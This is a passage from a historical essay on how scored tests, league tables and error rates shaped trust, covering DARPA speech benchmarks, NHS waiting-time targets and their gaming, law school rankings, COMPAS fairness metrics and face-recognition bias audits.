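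A visitor said that frequent tests might encourage researchers to "hug the shore" instead of trying risky, long-term ideas. A senior researcher replied that giving less weight to evaluation would "surely torpedo progress", and that the way to encourage innovation was to choose harder problems. Someone from the government added that anyone with an unconventional approach still needed a way to show that it helped.

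Six years after Wayne's programme began, a researcher was defending the tests, while some of the government people whom the tests were supposed to reassure wanted more freedom for researchers. Porter's account can partly explain this, since a group that has regained its funders' trust has less need of a strict rule, and the funders can relax. But it does not explain why the researchers wanted to keep the tests. They had apparently discovered that the tests helped them do their work, or at least get published and funded.

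### IBM's tests without the sceptics

IBM had been working in much the same way since the 1970s, without a hostile funder. According to Jelinek, the company started research on speech because it feared that computers would become so powerful that customers would stop needing better ones, and somebody suggested that speech recognition would use a lot of computing power.

Jelinek's group treated speech as a message that arrives through a noisy channel. Given a sound A, their system looked for the most likely words W, which are those that maximize P(A|W) × P(W). P(A|W) is the probability of the sound if someone says those words, and P(W) is the probability that someone says those words. "Persian see" and "Persian Sea" fit the sound equally well, but if "Sea" is 200 times as likely as "see" to follow "the Persian", the system should choose "Sea".

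The engineers estimated P(W) by counting sequences of three words in a large body of text. Some good sequences never appeared there, and a simple count would give them a probability of zero, so the system would always get them wrong. To avoid this, the engineers mixed in the frequencies of pairs and single words. They needed data to find the right mixture, because linguistic theory could not provide it, and a fixed test to see whether a new version of the system made fewer mistakes than the old one.

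This is a good reason to use scored tests even if everyone trusts you. IBM's engineers did have to satisfy their managers, because they had promised them a system that worked almost in real time by 1984. But Jelinek doesn't describe the tests as a response to suspicion, and he doesn't mention Pierce's letter.

Handwriting recognition provides an even earlier example. According to Orr and Kang, Bill Highleyman of Bell Labs and his colleague Kamentsky collected 1,800 letters and digits from 50 people around 1960 and put them on punched cards. When they used the cards to test a method whose inventors had reported 78.4 per cent accuracy, they measured only 19.6 per cent. Other laboratories asked for copies, and Highleyman offered to post them to anyone who paid for reproduction and shipping. He warned that the collection was an incomplete and temporary standard. The researchers who used his data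 had reason to doubt one another's results, but no funder forced them to share a test.

Distrust by powerful outsiders therefore helps explain why DARPA made scored tests a condition of its programme and brought in NIST as the examiner, but it cannot explain who invented such tests in AI. An engineer at IBM could find out whether his own system had improved without a government agency withholding the test answers.

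Cost mattered as well. Shared tests need shared data, which Jelinek's group at IBM wanted anyway, so that other organisations would help pay for dictionaries and large collections of text. In 1987 Jelinek visited Wayne's superior at DARPA to ask for a national collection of language data, which led to the founding of the Linguistic Data Consortium.

Another explanation is that the field grew too large to rely on personal contacts. *To Build Our Future, We Must Know Our Past* (2023), a study based on interviews with language researchers, gives some evidence for this. Senior researchers recalled a time of "patient money" from DARPA, when they could show a small demonstration and impress colleagues who all knew each other. Many of them dated the rise of benchmarks to the late 1990s and early 2000s, when the field was growing quickly, and some thought benchmarks had replaced personal contacts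 for keeping track of progress. This explanation is close to Porter's account of why physicists could rely on personal judgment for so long. But the field's growth doesn't explain the timing of Wayne's programme, since he introduced his tests about ten years earlier.

### What the scores shut out

The sociologists Bernard Koch and David Peterson are more critical of this history. In "From Protoscience to Epistemic Monoculture" (2024), they argue that benchmarks helped to turn AI into a field with a single dominant way of judging research. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (2025), a review of criticisms of AI tests, summarises their argument that when researchers must beat the highest score to publish in the best places, "the safest research choice becomes incrementally advancing proven methods, not innovating new ones". Koch and Peterson note that several approaches, including boosting and support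 vector machines, faded quickly after about 2014, when deep learning took over. They partly blame tests that suited deep learning because its scores rise reliably with more data and computing power.

The officials on the 1992 panel had made nearly the same complaint about hidden Markov models. But it is hard to tell whether a method lost because the tests were narrow or because it was worse. Support vector machines had themselves risen through such tests. Barocas and his co-authors recount that MNIST, a benchmark of handwritten digits introduced in 1998, became a showcase for this family of methods in the early 2000s, when they briefly had the best results. Such tests first raised the standing of these methods and later lowered it, so they did not simply favor established methods.

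The history of speech recognition gives some support to both sides. A few groups were combining neural networks with hidden Markov models by about 1990, but most of the field ignored them for two decades. Around 2011, researchers showed on Switchboard and other tests that neural networks now did much better. The shared test made it easy to recognise a better method once it had arrived, but may have discouraged people from working on it while it was still behind.

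Orr and Kang are more concerned with what a score leaves out, such as the labour, energy and money that go into a system. Their clearest example is a later competition in which Netflix paid $1 million for a more accurate way of predicting film ratings but never used the winning entry, because the extra accuracy did not justify the engineering work. They do accept that DARPA's version of the tests gave the field a framework that funders trusted.

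### A score for translation

When DARPA returned to machine translation in 1991, Wayne expected that developing ways to evaluate it would be an important part of the first phase. The word error rate was little help, because a sentence can have many good translations and a system should not lose marks for choosing a different one from the reference translation. DARPA's evaluators in the early 1990s therefore had people judge how much of the meaning had survived and whether the English was fluent. This was too slow and expensive for researchers to do every time they changed a program.

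In 2001 researchers at IBM proposed an automatic score called BLEU, which counts how many of the words and short phrases in a machine's translation also appear in translations by people. It had obvious faults. A program that wrote "cavies" where the human translators had all written "guinea pigs" would lose marks, just as it would for a mistranslation. But once a few people had translated the test sentences, anyone could score a new program in seconds.

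## Audits, league tables and targets in public services, 1980 to today

Reactivity matters especially in public services because teachers, surgeons and university deans can change what they do when they know they will be measured, and they often have good reason to. A translation program can't respond this way to being scored with BLEU, although its developers can. Since the 1980s British governments have used published indicators to manage schools, hospitals and universities, and an American magazine has ranked law schools. Researchers have therefore had several decades to study how people behave when a number affects their jobs and reputations.

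### Why ministers asked for indicators

For about thirty years after the Second World War, British governments mostly left professionals alone. Doctors in the National Health Service (NHS) decided how to treat their patients, teachers largely decided what to teach, and a committee of mainly academics divided grants among the universities. In 1976 the Labour prime minister James Callaghan told teachers that they had to satisfy parents and industry. The Conservatives who took office in 1979 wanted to control spending, and many of them thought that professions ran public services partly for their own convenience. The NHS got its first national set of performance indicators in 1983, the universities' funding committee began rating research in 1986, and the government published the first tables of English secondary schools' exam results in 1992.

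A scandal later gave ministers a stronger reason to distrust doctors. An unusually high number of babies died after heart surgery at the Bristol Royal Infirmary in the late 1980s and early 1990s, and the operations continued for years after colleagues raised concerns. Disciplinary objectivity depends on trained people checking one another, and those checks failed at Bristol.

The engineers and accountants Porter studied wrote rules to defend themselves, but British ministers chose most of the indicators and imposed them on the professionals. The wish for control therefore explains at least as much here as distrust does. In the NHS, managers came closest to Porter's pattern. Bevan and Hood (2006), in *What's Measured Is What Matters*, observed that targets often appealed to public managers, who otherwise had to pursue conflicting and half-stated objectives and could fail whatever they did.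 Targets also gave managers a clear role among powerful professionals. For example, a manager could tell a surgeon how long his patients had been waiting, even though she had no say in how he operated.

### What an auditor can check

Someone has to check indicators and the organisations that report them. Michael Power argued in *The Audit Society* (1997) that auditors often end up examining an organisation's controls instead of its work. A university auditor, for example, can't sit through thousands of lectures, and may not be able to tell a good lecture on organic chemistry from a bad one. The auditor instead passes a department if it has a procedure for reviewing lectures and someone has signed the forms.

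Power thought this could go wrong in two ways. A department may keep its paperwork separate from its teaching, in which case the audit tells outsiders very little. Or the paperwork may start to shape the teaching, because lecturers prefer courses whose results are easy to document. He also noticed that failures seldom discredit auditing. When a company collapses soon after its auditors approved the accounts, politicians usually ask for more auditing. (He was less concerned with the fact that companies pay their own auditors.)

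Power concluded that the growth of auditing would probably make government neither more open nor more democratic, because managers' ideas of accountability were displacing accountability to voters. Bogdanor's review for Times Higher Education, *In checking, we trust*, called this conclusion hard to quarrel with. Even Josephine Maltby's reply, *There is no such thing as an audit society*, starts by acknowledging how successful the idea has been among social scientists and journalists. But Power relied mainly on argument and examples, from which it is difficult to tell how often a check on paperwork misses what matters.

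Surgical checklists provide a better test, because researchers can count deaths. In 2009 Alex Haynes and colleagues reported that the death rate after surgery fell from 1.5 to 0.8 per cent after eight hospitals around the world introduced a short checklist for operating teams. The Canadian province of Ontario then required its hospitals to report how often they used one. David Urbach and colleagues (2014) studied 101 of these hospitals, nearly all of which reported using the checklist almost every time. The death rate was 0.71 per cent before the checklist and 0.65 per cent after, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Perhaps Ontario's surgery was already safe enough that a checklist could add little. But Power would also expect this result if some teams were ticking the boxes without having the conversations the checklist called for.

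### Campbell, Goodhart and Strathern

Donald Campbell, an American psychologist, wanted governments to test their social programmes with proper experiments, and he worried about the data they would use. In *Assessing the Impact of Planned Social Change* (1976) he wrote that the more people use a quantitative social indicator to make decisions, "the more subject it will be to corruption pressures". He added that it would also become more likely to "distort and corrupt the social processes it is intended to monitor". This is now called Campbell's law. One of his examples came from Texarkana, on the border of Texas and Arkansas, where schools paid contractors according to how much their pupils' test scores rose. The contractors taught the children the answers to questions that were going to be on the test. (AI developers have a related problem when test questions turn up in their training data.)

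Charles Goodhart, an economist at the Bank of England, had made a narrower point at a conference in Sydney in 1975. Equations fitted to earlier data suggested that the Bank could control the growth of money through interest rates, but they failed badly after 1971, when the Bank began to rely on them. Goodhart remarked that any observed statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". Bevan and Hood connect Goodhart's law with the government's money-supply targets of the 1980s, but he stated it before Britain had published any such targets.

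The most familiar wording of Goodhart's law comes from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern, writing in 1997 about the assessment of British universities: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." She adapted it from a similar sentence by Keith Hoskin, a historian of accounting. Her version is easier to remember than Goodhart's but also stronger, since he said only that regularities *tend* to collapse. Campbell's law adds that the work itself can get worse.

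### Ten hours and two tasks

In 1991 the economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom explained how this can happen even if nobody cheats and the measure is accurate. In their model, an employee divides her effort between several tasks, some of which her employer can measure better than others. Because her time and energy are limited, putting more effort into one task makes it harder to put effort into another. If her employer rewards her for the tasks that are easier to measure, she puts less effort into the rest.

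Suppose a teacher works ten hours a week. She spends *a* hours preparing pupils for a test and *b* hours on things the test leaves out, such as writing long essays. The school sees only the test score, which equals *a*. The value of the teaching is *a* × *b*, because pupils need both. If she splits her time evenly, the score is 5 and the value is 25. If the school rewards the score and she raises test preparation to eight hours, the score rises to 8 but the value falls to 16.

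How far she moves depends on the reward. Suppose she cares about the value of her teaching as much as the school does, and each point of score earns her a bonus worth *p*. She chooses *a* to maximise *a*(10 − *a*) + *pa*, which gives *a* = 5 + *p*/2. The value of her teaching is then 25 − *p*²/4.

| Bonus per point | Hours on the test | Hours on the rest | Score | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 25 |
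| 2 | 6 | 4 | 6 | 24 |
| 4 | 7 | 3 | 7 | 21 |
| 6 | 8 | 2 | 8 | 16 |
| 10 | 10 | 0 | 10 | 0 |

A small bonus does little harm, but the loss grows with the square of the bonus, much as the loss from Dupuit's toll grew with the square of the toll.

The example also shows why Goodhart's regularity collapses. Before the bonus, a teacher who worked eight hours would score 4 and produce a value of 16, and one who worked twelve hours would score 6 and produce 36. An inspector who compared them would find that value equals the score squared, so the score would be an excellent guide to good teaching. Once the school pays for scores, the inspector would still expect a teacher who scores 8 to produce a value of 64, but she produces only 16.

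Holmström and Milgrom showed that an employer may do best to pay a fixed salary, even if she can measure one of an employee's two tasks perfectly. This holds if the employee would do a reasonable amount of work anyway and the measured task is worth nothing without the other. They also suggested dividing jobs so that one person does the tasks that are easy to measure and another does the rest.

However, the example assumes that the teacher already uses all ten hours well. If she had instead been spending three hours on each task and wasting the other four, the value would have been 9. A bonus that moved her to eight hours on the measured task and two on essays would raise the value to 16, even though she still neglected essays. So the model alone isn't enough to determine whether a particular target does harm, which depends on how much slack there was and how much the unmeasured work suffers.

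### What law schools did about their rank

*U.S. News & World Report* has ranked American law schools every year since 1990. During the 2000s its formula gave 40 per cent of the weight to schools' reputation among academics, lawyers and judges. Students' entrance test scores and college grades made up most of another 25 per cent, and the rest depended mainly on graduates' jobs and schools' spending. The sociologists Wendy Espeland and Michael Sauder studied the effects of the rankings in *Engines of Anxiety* (2016), a book based on more than 200 interviews with deans, other staff and students. For an earlier article they interviewed 137 administrators and faculty members. According to ABA Journal's *Law Deans Hate Rankings, but Help Perpetuate Them, Article Says*, they found that most schools had adopted strategies to manipulate their rank, and that many spent heavily on what amounted to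 an arms race.

Some of these strategies changed only the figures. For years, the magazine used the median entrance test score of full-time first-year students only. Suppose seven students have scores of 150, 152, 156, 160, 161, 163 and 165, which gives a median of 160. If the school moves the two lowest scorers into a part-time evening programme, the median rises to 161, although the school still teaches the same seven students. Schools also gave temporary jobs to their own graduates so that they would count as employed. The magazine and the American Bar Association later tightened the rules on which jobs counted, but Sauder, who described "a continual game" in an interview carried by GSRA (2016), did not expect this to stop anyone.

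Other strategies changed the schools themselves. Many schools moved scholarship money from students who needed it to students with high test scores, who were often better off. Contexts' *Rating the Rankings* describes staff reactions to the results that ranged from champagne and bonuses to emergency meetings and fears of dismissal. Rankings could also reinforce themselves, because few professors know much about the roughly 190 schools they are asked to rate. Espeland and Sauder found that a school's earlier rank affected its later reputation score.

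A review of the book published by the AAUP, the American professors' association, described this as a fairly grim picture. But Espeland and Sauder had no group of unranked schools for comparison, since the magazine ranked practically all of them, and their interviewees had a motive to blame the rankings for unpopular decisions. There is strong evidence that rankings changed how schools behaved, but much weaker evidence that they led schools to train worse lawyers. The rankings also helped applicants, who previously had little to go on except a school's brochures and general reputation.

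In November 2022 Yale's law school announced that it would stop sending data to the magazine. Harvard's followed the same day, and dozens of others did soon after. Yale probably risked less by leaving than any other school, because it had come first in every annual ranking. This fits Porter's view that secure experts avoid such rules. The magazine kept ranking the schools from public data, but it gave much more weight to jobs and bar exam results and cut the combined weight of entrance scores and college grades to less than a tenth of the total.

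### Hospitals under "targets and terror"

From 2001 the English health department gave each NHS organisation a yearly rating of zero to three stars, based on about 50 targets. A small group of key targets, several of them about waiting times, counted most. The government published the ratings, gave high scorers more independence and threatened the managers of low scorers with dismissal. Bevan and Hood called this "targets and terror" and compared it to Soviet planning. Soviet factory directors knew that greatly exceeding one year's plan would bring a harder plan the next year, so wise directors exceeded it by 5 per cent rather than 25.

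Reported performance improved quickly, but Bevan and Hood also collected signs that some of the improvement was false.

| Target | Reported change | Signs of gaming |
|---|---|---|
| Patients spend no more than four hours in the emergency department | Share over four hours fell from 23% in 2002 to 5.3% in spring 2004 | Hospitals kept patients in ambulances outside and cancelled operations while inspectors were counting |
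| Ambulances reach 75% of life-threatening emergencies within eight minutes | Some services managed only 40% in 1999–2000; the worst reached nearly 70% by 2003 | A third of services had "corrected" their response times |
| Nobody waits over 12 months for a planned admission by March 2003 | Almost nobody did | Three of 41 organisations had deliberately misreported their lists |

Inspectors could detect the ambulance services' corrections from the distribution of response times. The number of calls should decline fairly smoothly as response times get longer. Some services instead had a spike at eight minutes and very few calls just after it, which suggests that staff had changed times of eight to nine minutes to fall within the limit. Services also defined life-threatening emergencies differently. Some put fewer than 10 per cent of their calls in this category and others more than 50 per cent.

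Official figures for 2004–05 showed 96 per cent of emergency patients leaving within four hours, but only 77 per cent of patients in a survey said that they had. People may misjudge how long they waited, though a gap of 19 percentage points is large. One hospital found an honest way to avoid a 12-hour limit on how long emergency patients could wait on a trolley for a bed. It put the trolleys in a hallway and called them beds. ("Honest" is generous, but the patients really were lying on them.)

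In the worst case, which resembles the two-task model, an eye department met its target for new patients' appointments by cancelling and delaying follow-up appointments, which did not count towards the target. Records showed that 25 patients lost their sight over two years as a result, and this was probably an underestimate. The stars were also a poor guide to quality. A study of adult intensive care found no relation between a hospital's stars and how well its patients did, and the Bristol hospital would not have lost a star over the heart deaths there.

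Bevan and Hood could not say how much of the improvement was real, because nobody had systematically audited the data. Their evidence came from scattered inquiries, which found gaming in between 7 and 33 per cent of the organisations examined. They wanted to keep targets because the alternatives had failed before, but they recommended independent audits of the data, visits by inspectors, and some uncertainty about what inspectors would measure and when.

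Their argument for uncertainty relies on an extreme case. Harold Shipman, a family doctor, murdered at least 215 of his patients between 1975 and 1998. A statistician later showed that a routine check of death rates, applied to the old records, would have identified him in 1988. But Shipman seemed able to stop killing when he thought he was under suspicion. If he had known about such a check, he could have kept his patients' death rate just below the level that triggered it.

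### England compared with Scotland

Ministers in London set health policy for the whole United Kingdom until 1999, when Scotland took control of its own health service. Scotland kept a 12-month guarantee but did not publish hospitals' results or threaten their managers. To test whether England's targets had really reduced waits, Propper, Sutton and colleagues (2007), in *Did 'targets and terror' Reduce Waiting Times in England for Hospital Care?*, compared the change in England with the change in Scotland over the same years. This method, called difference-in-differences, cancels out anything that affected both countries equally. The share of people on the waiting list who had waited more than six months fell by 6 to 9 percentage points more in England than in Scotland.

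The estimate varied because Scotland's published figures left out patients whom hospitals had marked as unavailable or of low priority. In December 2002 just under 109,000 people were waiting in Scotland, but the published statistics covered fewer than 79,000 of them and showed hardly anyone waiting more than a year. Scotland's figures were therefore misleading too, although its health service was run without much terror.

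A second study, *Incentives and Targets in Hospital Care* (Propper, Sutton and colleagues, 2008), looked for the side effects that Holmström and Milgrom's model predicts. Compared with Scotland, the targets cut the average wait by 13 days and the wait at the 90th percentile, which one patient in ten exceeds, by 55 days. English hospitals carried out 11 per cent more planned admissions than they would have on the Scottish trend. They did not discharge patients earlier or admit fewer emergencies. The death rate within 30 days of admission also fell relative to Scotland, by 0.33 percentage points for all patients and 2.1 points for those with heart attacks.

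These results seem to contradict Bevan and Hood, but one reason for caution is that the estimate depends heavily on what happened in Scotland. The regression's coefficients imply that the average English wait fell by only 4 or 5 days, while the average Scottish wait rose by about 8. If English waits would have stayed level without the targets, the true effect was about a third of the estimate. Propper and her colleagues had reasons to think English waits would have risen, since the two countries had similar trends before 1999 and waits later lengthened in Wales and Northern Ireland as well.

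The other reason is that hospitals did manipulate their lists. Those with more patients about to exceed the limit suspended or removed more people from the list. When an extra 1 per cent of its patients were at risk of exceeding the limit, the average hospital admitted about 40 more patients over the next three months, but also suspended or removed around 20 more. The researchers found no sign that this harmed anyone, but their measures of quality covered only patients whom hospitals treated, so they may have missed people removed from the list.

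Later research on the four-hour limit supports both sides. Jonathan Gruber, Thomas Hoe and George Stoye estimated in *Saving Lives by Tying Hands* (2023) that the limit shortened affected patients' waits by about 20 minutes. It also distorted medical decisions, since doctors ordered more tests and admitted patients they would otherwise have sent home. Yet deaths among affected patients fell by about 14 per cent, apparently because of faster treatment. A spike in the data just before four hours can therefore be a sign of both gaming and better care.

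A similar comparison is possible for schools because Wales stopped publishing league tables in 2001 while England continued. Simon Burgess, Deborah Wilson and Jack Worth (2013) found that Welsh pupils' results at age 16 then fell behind those of similar English pupils by almost two grades in total, for example a D instead of a C in two subjects. Schools near the top were not affected. The effect is large, but the tables were based on the same exam results, so part of the gap may be due to English schools becoming better at preparing pupils for exams.

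On average, the English targets probably did more good than harm, at least where nearly everyone agreed that the measured problem was serious. Propper and her colleagues suggest that staff may have seen shorter waits as a shared mission, and the government was also spending much more on the NHS at the time. In the two-task model, there may have been slack and extra hours to use. But averages can hide a disaster at a single hospital. In 2013 a public inquiry into appalling neglect at Stafford Hospital partly blamed its leaders' focus on waiting targets and finances.

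The government tightened the limit on waits for planned treatment to 18 weeks in 2008, as OHE's *You Don't Always Get What You Want* recounts. Hospitals later stopped meeting it. In September 2025 ministers returned to league tables of NHS organisations and again promised more freedom to the highest-ranked.

### Whether published numbers restore trust

Shorter waits are a good reason to publish targets, but politicians also said that published results would help the public trust public services. Onora O'Neill, a philosopher at Cambridge, disputed this in her 2002 Reith Lectures for the BBC, published as *A Question of Trust*. She doubted that there was a crisis of trust, because people who tell pollsters that they distrust institutions still take their medicine and drink tap water.

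O'Neill's main argument is that indicators in theory make professionals accountable to the public, but in practice make them accountable to the regulators and departments that collect the figures. These bodies choose indicators that are easy to measure and control, and a teacher or nurse then has to choose between improving the figures and doing the job well. If she chooses the figures, the people she works with have a reason to trust her less. If the public learns that officials have arranged the figures, it has a reason to distrust those officials too. Publishing more information does not solve this, because people may write more evasively when they know their reports will be public. O'Neill wanted "intelligent accountability", in which institutions mostly govern themselves but report to independent people who have the time and experience to judge their work.

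Polls give O'Neill's scepticism about the crisis some support. Ipsos found that 82 per cent of British adults trusted doctors to tell the truth in 1983, and about 90 per cent did in the mid-2000s, so the public evidently did not share ministers' distrust of doctors. But trust stayed high through the harshest years of the star ratings, which counts against the claim that indicators damage it. O'Neill's remedy also has a weakness, because Bristol's surgeons had governed themselves. It works only if the outside judges are really independent and can see the results, so they probably need some of the numbers.

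Experiments test more directly whether publishing figures builds trust, though only among readers. In a 2013 paper, Stephan Grimmelikhuijsen and colleagues concluded from an experiment in the Netherlands and South Korea that greater transparency had little effect on trust in government and sometimes lowered it. This suggests that publishing figures does not reliably win over people who only read about an institution. Porter's outsiders, such as a rival agency or a drug company's lawyer, are different because they can use a published figure to force a change.

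Officials who publish a number also have to decide whether to say how uncertain it is, and many fear that doing so would make people trust them less. Anne Marthe van der Bles and colleagues (2020) tested this in five experiments with 5,780 people, including a replication on a national sample and a trial on the BBC News website. Participants read a short text containing a figure on a subject such as unemployment, migration or global temperature. Some saw only the figure, while others also saw a numerical range or a phrase saying that the true figure could be higher or lower. Those who were told about the uncertainty noticed it, but their trust in the figure and its source fell only slightly when the uncertainty was expressed in words, and hardly at all when it was given as a range.

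This suggests that the reactor study's narrow error bars were a mistake, because a wider range would probably have reduced trust only slightly at the start and preserved much more of it later. But the experiments tested how people responded to a single reading of a fairly uncontroversial number, not how an opponent might use the uncertainty in court or in Congress. Abel Gustafson and Ronald Rice reviewed the research in 2020 and found that error ranges usually had a neutral or positive effect on readers, while reports that experts disagreed tended to have a negative one.

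Claudia Schneider and colleagues (2021) showed 2,140 Americans a graphic about how well eye protection prevented the spread of Covid-19. Some versions said the quality of the evidence was high, some said it was low, and some did not mention it. People who were told the quality was low trusted the information less, while those who were told nothing about it reacted much like those who were told it was high. An organisation with low-quality evidence can therefore keep its readers' trust by not mentioning the quality.

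## Error rates used against the makers of algorithms, 2016 to 2026

Starting in 2016, journalists and academics calculated their own error rates for commercial software and broke them down by race and sex. Porter's engineers produced a number to protect themselves, and their opponents then used it against them. The software makers' critics produced the error rates themselves, so these cases are closer to the political calculations Deringer describes in England after 1688, which people made to attack their opponents.

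### The COMPAS risk score

Some American courts use a program called COMPAS to estimate how likely a defendant is to commit another crime. It gives each person a score from 1 to 10, based on their criminal record and a long questionnaire. Its maker, Northpointe, kept the formula secret, but the scores were public records in Broward County, Florida. The news organisation ProPublica obtained them for more than 7,000 people arrested there in 2013 and 2014. For *Machine Bias* (2016), Julia Angwin and her colleagues looked up who had faced new charges within two years. They treated any score of 5 or more as a prediction of new charges.

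The false-positive rate is the share of people without new charges who had scored 5 or higher on COMPAS. The miss rate is the share of people with new charges who had scored below 5. Precision is the share of people with a score of 5 or higher who later faced new charges.

| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Faced new charges within two years | 51% | 39% |
| False-positive rate | 45% | 23% |
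| Miss rate | 28% | 48% |
| Precision | 63% | 59% |

The table supports both ProPublica's criticism and Northpointe's reply. ProPublica stressed the false positives. Among people who faced no new charges, Black defendants were almost twice as likely as white ones to have had a high score. Northpointe answered that its high scores were about as likely to be right for Black defendants as for white ones.

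### Why COMPAS could not pass both tests

Suppose a program flags likely reoffenders in two groups of 1,000 people. Half of Group A and 30 per cent of Group B will reoffend. In both groups, 60 per cent of the people the program flags will reoffend, and it fails to flag 40 per cent of those who will, so Northpointe would call it fair.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People who will reoffend | 500 | 300 |
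| Of these, flagged | 300 | 180 |
| Everyone flagged | 500 | 300 |
| Flagged wrongly | 200 | 120 |
| People who will not reoffend | 500 | 700 |
| False-positive rate | 40% | 17% |

The program makes the same proportion of mistakes among the people it flags in each group. But it flags more people in Group A, where more will reoffend, and its mistakes there fall on a smaller number of people who won't. In general, if *p* is the share of a group that reoffends (the base rate):

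false-positive rate = [p / (1 − p)] × [(1 − precision) / precision] × (1 − miss rate)

The statistician Alexandra Chouldechova showed in *Fair Prediction with Disparate Impact* (2017) that if two groups have different base rates but the same precision and miss rate, their false-positive rates must differ, unless the program makes no false positives or flags nobody who reoffends. Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and Manish Raghavan proved a similar result for scores in 2016. No scoring method can fully satisfy both sides' standards unless the base rates are equal or the predictions are perfect.

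By the same formula, the difference in base rates accounts for roughly three-quarters of the gap ProPublica found. If COMPAS's overall precision of 61 per cent and miss rate of 37 per cent had applied to both races, the false-positive rates would still have been about 42 per cent for Black defendants and 26 per cent for white ones. This does not clear Northpointe, because the base rates count new charges instead of crimes. If police charge Black people more often for the same conduct, the base rates exaggerate the difference in reoffending, and the precision figures are misleading too.

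The county could require equal error rates instead. If the program's false-positive rate and miss rate were both 40 per cent in each group, it would flag 460 people in Group B, of whom only 180, or 39 per cent, would reoffend. A judge would then have to remember that most people flagged in Group A would reoffend but most of those flagged in Group B would not.

No calculation can show which arrangement is fairer. A judge wants to know how far to believe a score, so she will probably care most about precision. A defendant who would have stayed out of trouble cares about the chance that the program will flag him anyway. Choosing between the metrics means deciding which errors matter more, and this settles part of the political question before anyone has calculated anything. The rest depends on how the court responds to a flag, because a wrong one does much less harm if it leads to a weekly phone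 call than if it keeps the defendant in jail.

ProPublica's error rates never became a standard that COMPAS had to meet. In July 2016 the Wisconsin Supreme Court ruled that judges could keep considering COMPAS scores, as long as the scores did not determine the sentence. It required a written warning for judges, which had to mention that the formula was secret and that some studies had raised questions about how the program classified minority offenders.

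### Photographs of 1,270 parliamentarians

The makers of face-analysis software had a weaker defence, because people disagreed less about what counted as a mistake. IBM, Microsoft and the Chinese company Face++ sold programs that labelled a face in a photograph as male or female. Their documentation gave no accuracy figures on existing tests. In *Gender Shades*, Buolamwini and Gebru (2018) tested all three programs with the same access any customer had.

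Buolamwini and Gebru first had to build a test, because the existing ones contained few dark-skinned people. NIST, the examiner in DARPA's speech tests, had released a benchmark in 2015 that it meant to be geographically diverse, but 80 per cent of the subjects were lighter-skinned and only 4.4 per cent were darker-skinned women. Buolamwini and Gebru collected official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament from Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden, and a dermatologist classified their skin. The table shows how often each company's program was wrong.

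| Company | Everyone | Darker women | Darker men | Lighter women | Lighter men |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 6.3% | 20.8% | 6.0% | 1.7% | 0.0% |
| Face++ | 10.0% | 34.5% | 0.7% | 6.0% | 0.8% |
| IBM | 12.1% | 34.7% | 12.0% | 7.1% | 0.3% |

The abstract of "Gender Shades" gives maximum error rates of 34.7 per cent for darker-skinned women and 0.8 per cent for lighter-skinned men. The first figure is IBM's and the second is Face++'s, though readers can easily take them for one program's results. IBM's error rate for lighter-skinned men was 0.3 per cent, so the gap for IBM alone was slightly larger.

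As with the TIMIT speech recordings, an average could hide the problem. If IBM's program had been tested on the mix of people in NIST's benchmark, with the same error rate for each group, its overall error rate would have been about 5 per cent instead of 12.

The portraits from Rwanda and Senegal varied more in pose and lighting, so a company could have blamed the photographs for its program's errors. Buolamwini and Gebru therefore looked separately at the South African portraits, which were of good quality and showed people with a wide range of skin types. The errors followed the same pattern, and all of Microsoft's were on darker-skinned women.

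### What the named companies did

The researchers sent the three companies the paper in December 2017, about two months before making it public. All three released new versions of their programs within about six months. Raji and Buolamwini (2019), in *Actionable Auditing*, tested these versions on the same portraits in August 2018. The gap in error rates between the best- and worst-served groups had fallen from 20.8 to 1.5 percentage points at Microsoft, from about 34 to 3.6 at Face++, and from 34.4 to 16.7 at IBM. Overall errors also fell, so the companies had not narrowed the gap simply by making the programs worse for white men. Northpointe, by contrast, could not have met both sides' standards by building a slightly better program.

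Raji and Buolamwini also tested two companies that the first study had not named. Amazon's program misclassified 31.4 per cent of darker-skinned women, and the program from Kairos, a smaller firm, misclassified about 22.5 per cent. This suggests that publicity made a difference, but nobody had tested either program in 2017, so the comparison is weaker than the one between English and Scottish waiting lists. The companies named in the first study could also have improved on these portraits without improving as much elsewhere. The researchers had not given anyone the test set, but the paper contained enough information to reconstruct it.

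IBM ran its own version of the test and reported an error rate of 3.5 per cent for darker-skinned women, while Raji and Buolamwini measured 17 per cent. IBM had counted only answers with a confidence score of at least 99 per cent. That might be reasonable for a customer who discards less certain answers, but IBM had again chosen the metric, and its choice made the error rate look almost five times lower.

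Civil-rights groups, Amazon shareholders and Kamala Harris, then a senator, cited *Gender Shades* in letters about police use of face recognition, although the paper measured errors in classifying gender, which is a different task from identifying a person. In June 2020, during nationwide protests over racism and policing, IBM left the face recognition market, Amazon suspended police use of its product for a year, and Microsoft said it would not sell to the police without a federal law. The protests probably explain the timing, but critics already had a specific complaint because of the error rates.

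### From gender labels to false matches

In a study published in December 2019, NIST tested 189 face recognition algorithms from 99 developers on 18 million photographs from government databases. A false positive means that the software matches photographs of two different people. When the algorithms compared one photograph with another, as a phone or a passport gate does, false positives were often 10 to 100 times more common for Asian and African American faces than for white ones. At a hundredfold difference, a gate that wrongly accepts one white impostor in 10,000 would accept one in 100 from another group.

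The study also found that some algorithms from Asian countries showed no such dramatic difference between Asian and white faces. In searches of a large set of photographs, the algorithms with the most equal error rates were also among the most accurate. A company could therefore no longer say that the problem was unavoidable, but one whose algorithm did well could use NIST's figures to defend its product and distinguish it from competitors' products.

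NIST has kept measuring how each algorithm's errors vary with age, sex and race, and last updated its summary table in *FRTE Demographics* in March 2025. Large gaps can still appear in use. In December 2025 the British Home Office published tests of the software police used to search custody photographs. At one setting, the false-positive rate was 0.04 per cent for white people, 4.0 per cent for Asian people and 5.5 per cent for Black people. *The Guardian* reported that police leaders had earlier ordered a stricter setting, which greatly reduced the bias, but reversed the order after forces complained that they were losing leads. The stricter setting had cut the share of searches that produced a possible match from 56 to 14 per cent.

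Governments have mostly regulated what people may do with a face recognition match. Since February 2025, the European Union's AI Act has banned most live face recognition by police in public places, with exceptions for serious cases. The United States still relies largely on state and city rules. Detroit police had arrested an innocent man after a false match, and in 2024 the city agreed that they would not arrest anyone based on a match alone. These rules do not set a maximum gap in error rates, so that gap, which started the argument, has less legal force than a dam's benefit-cost ratio.

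### A ratio that employers must publish

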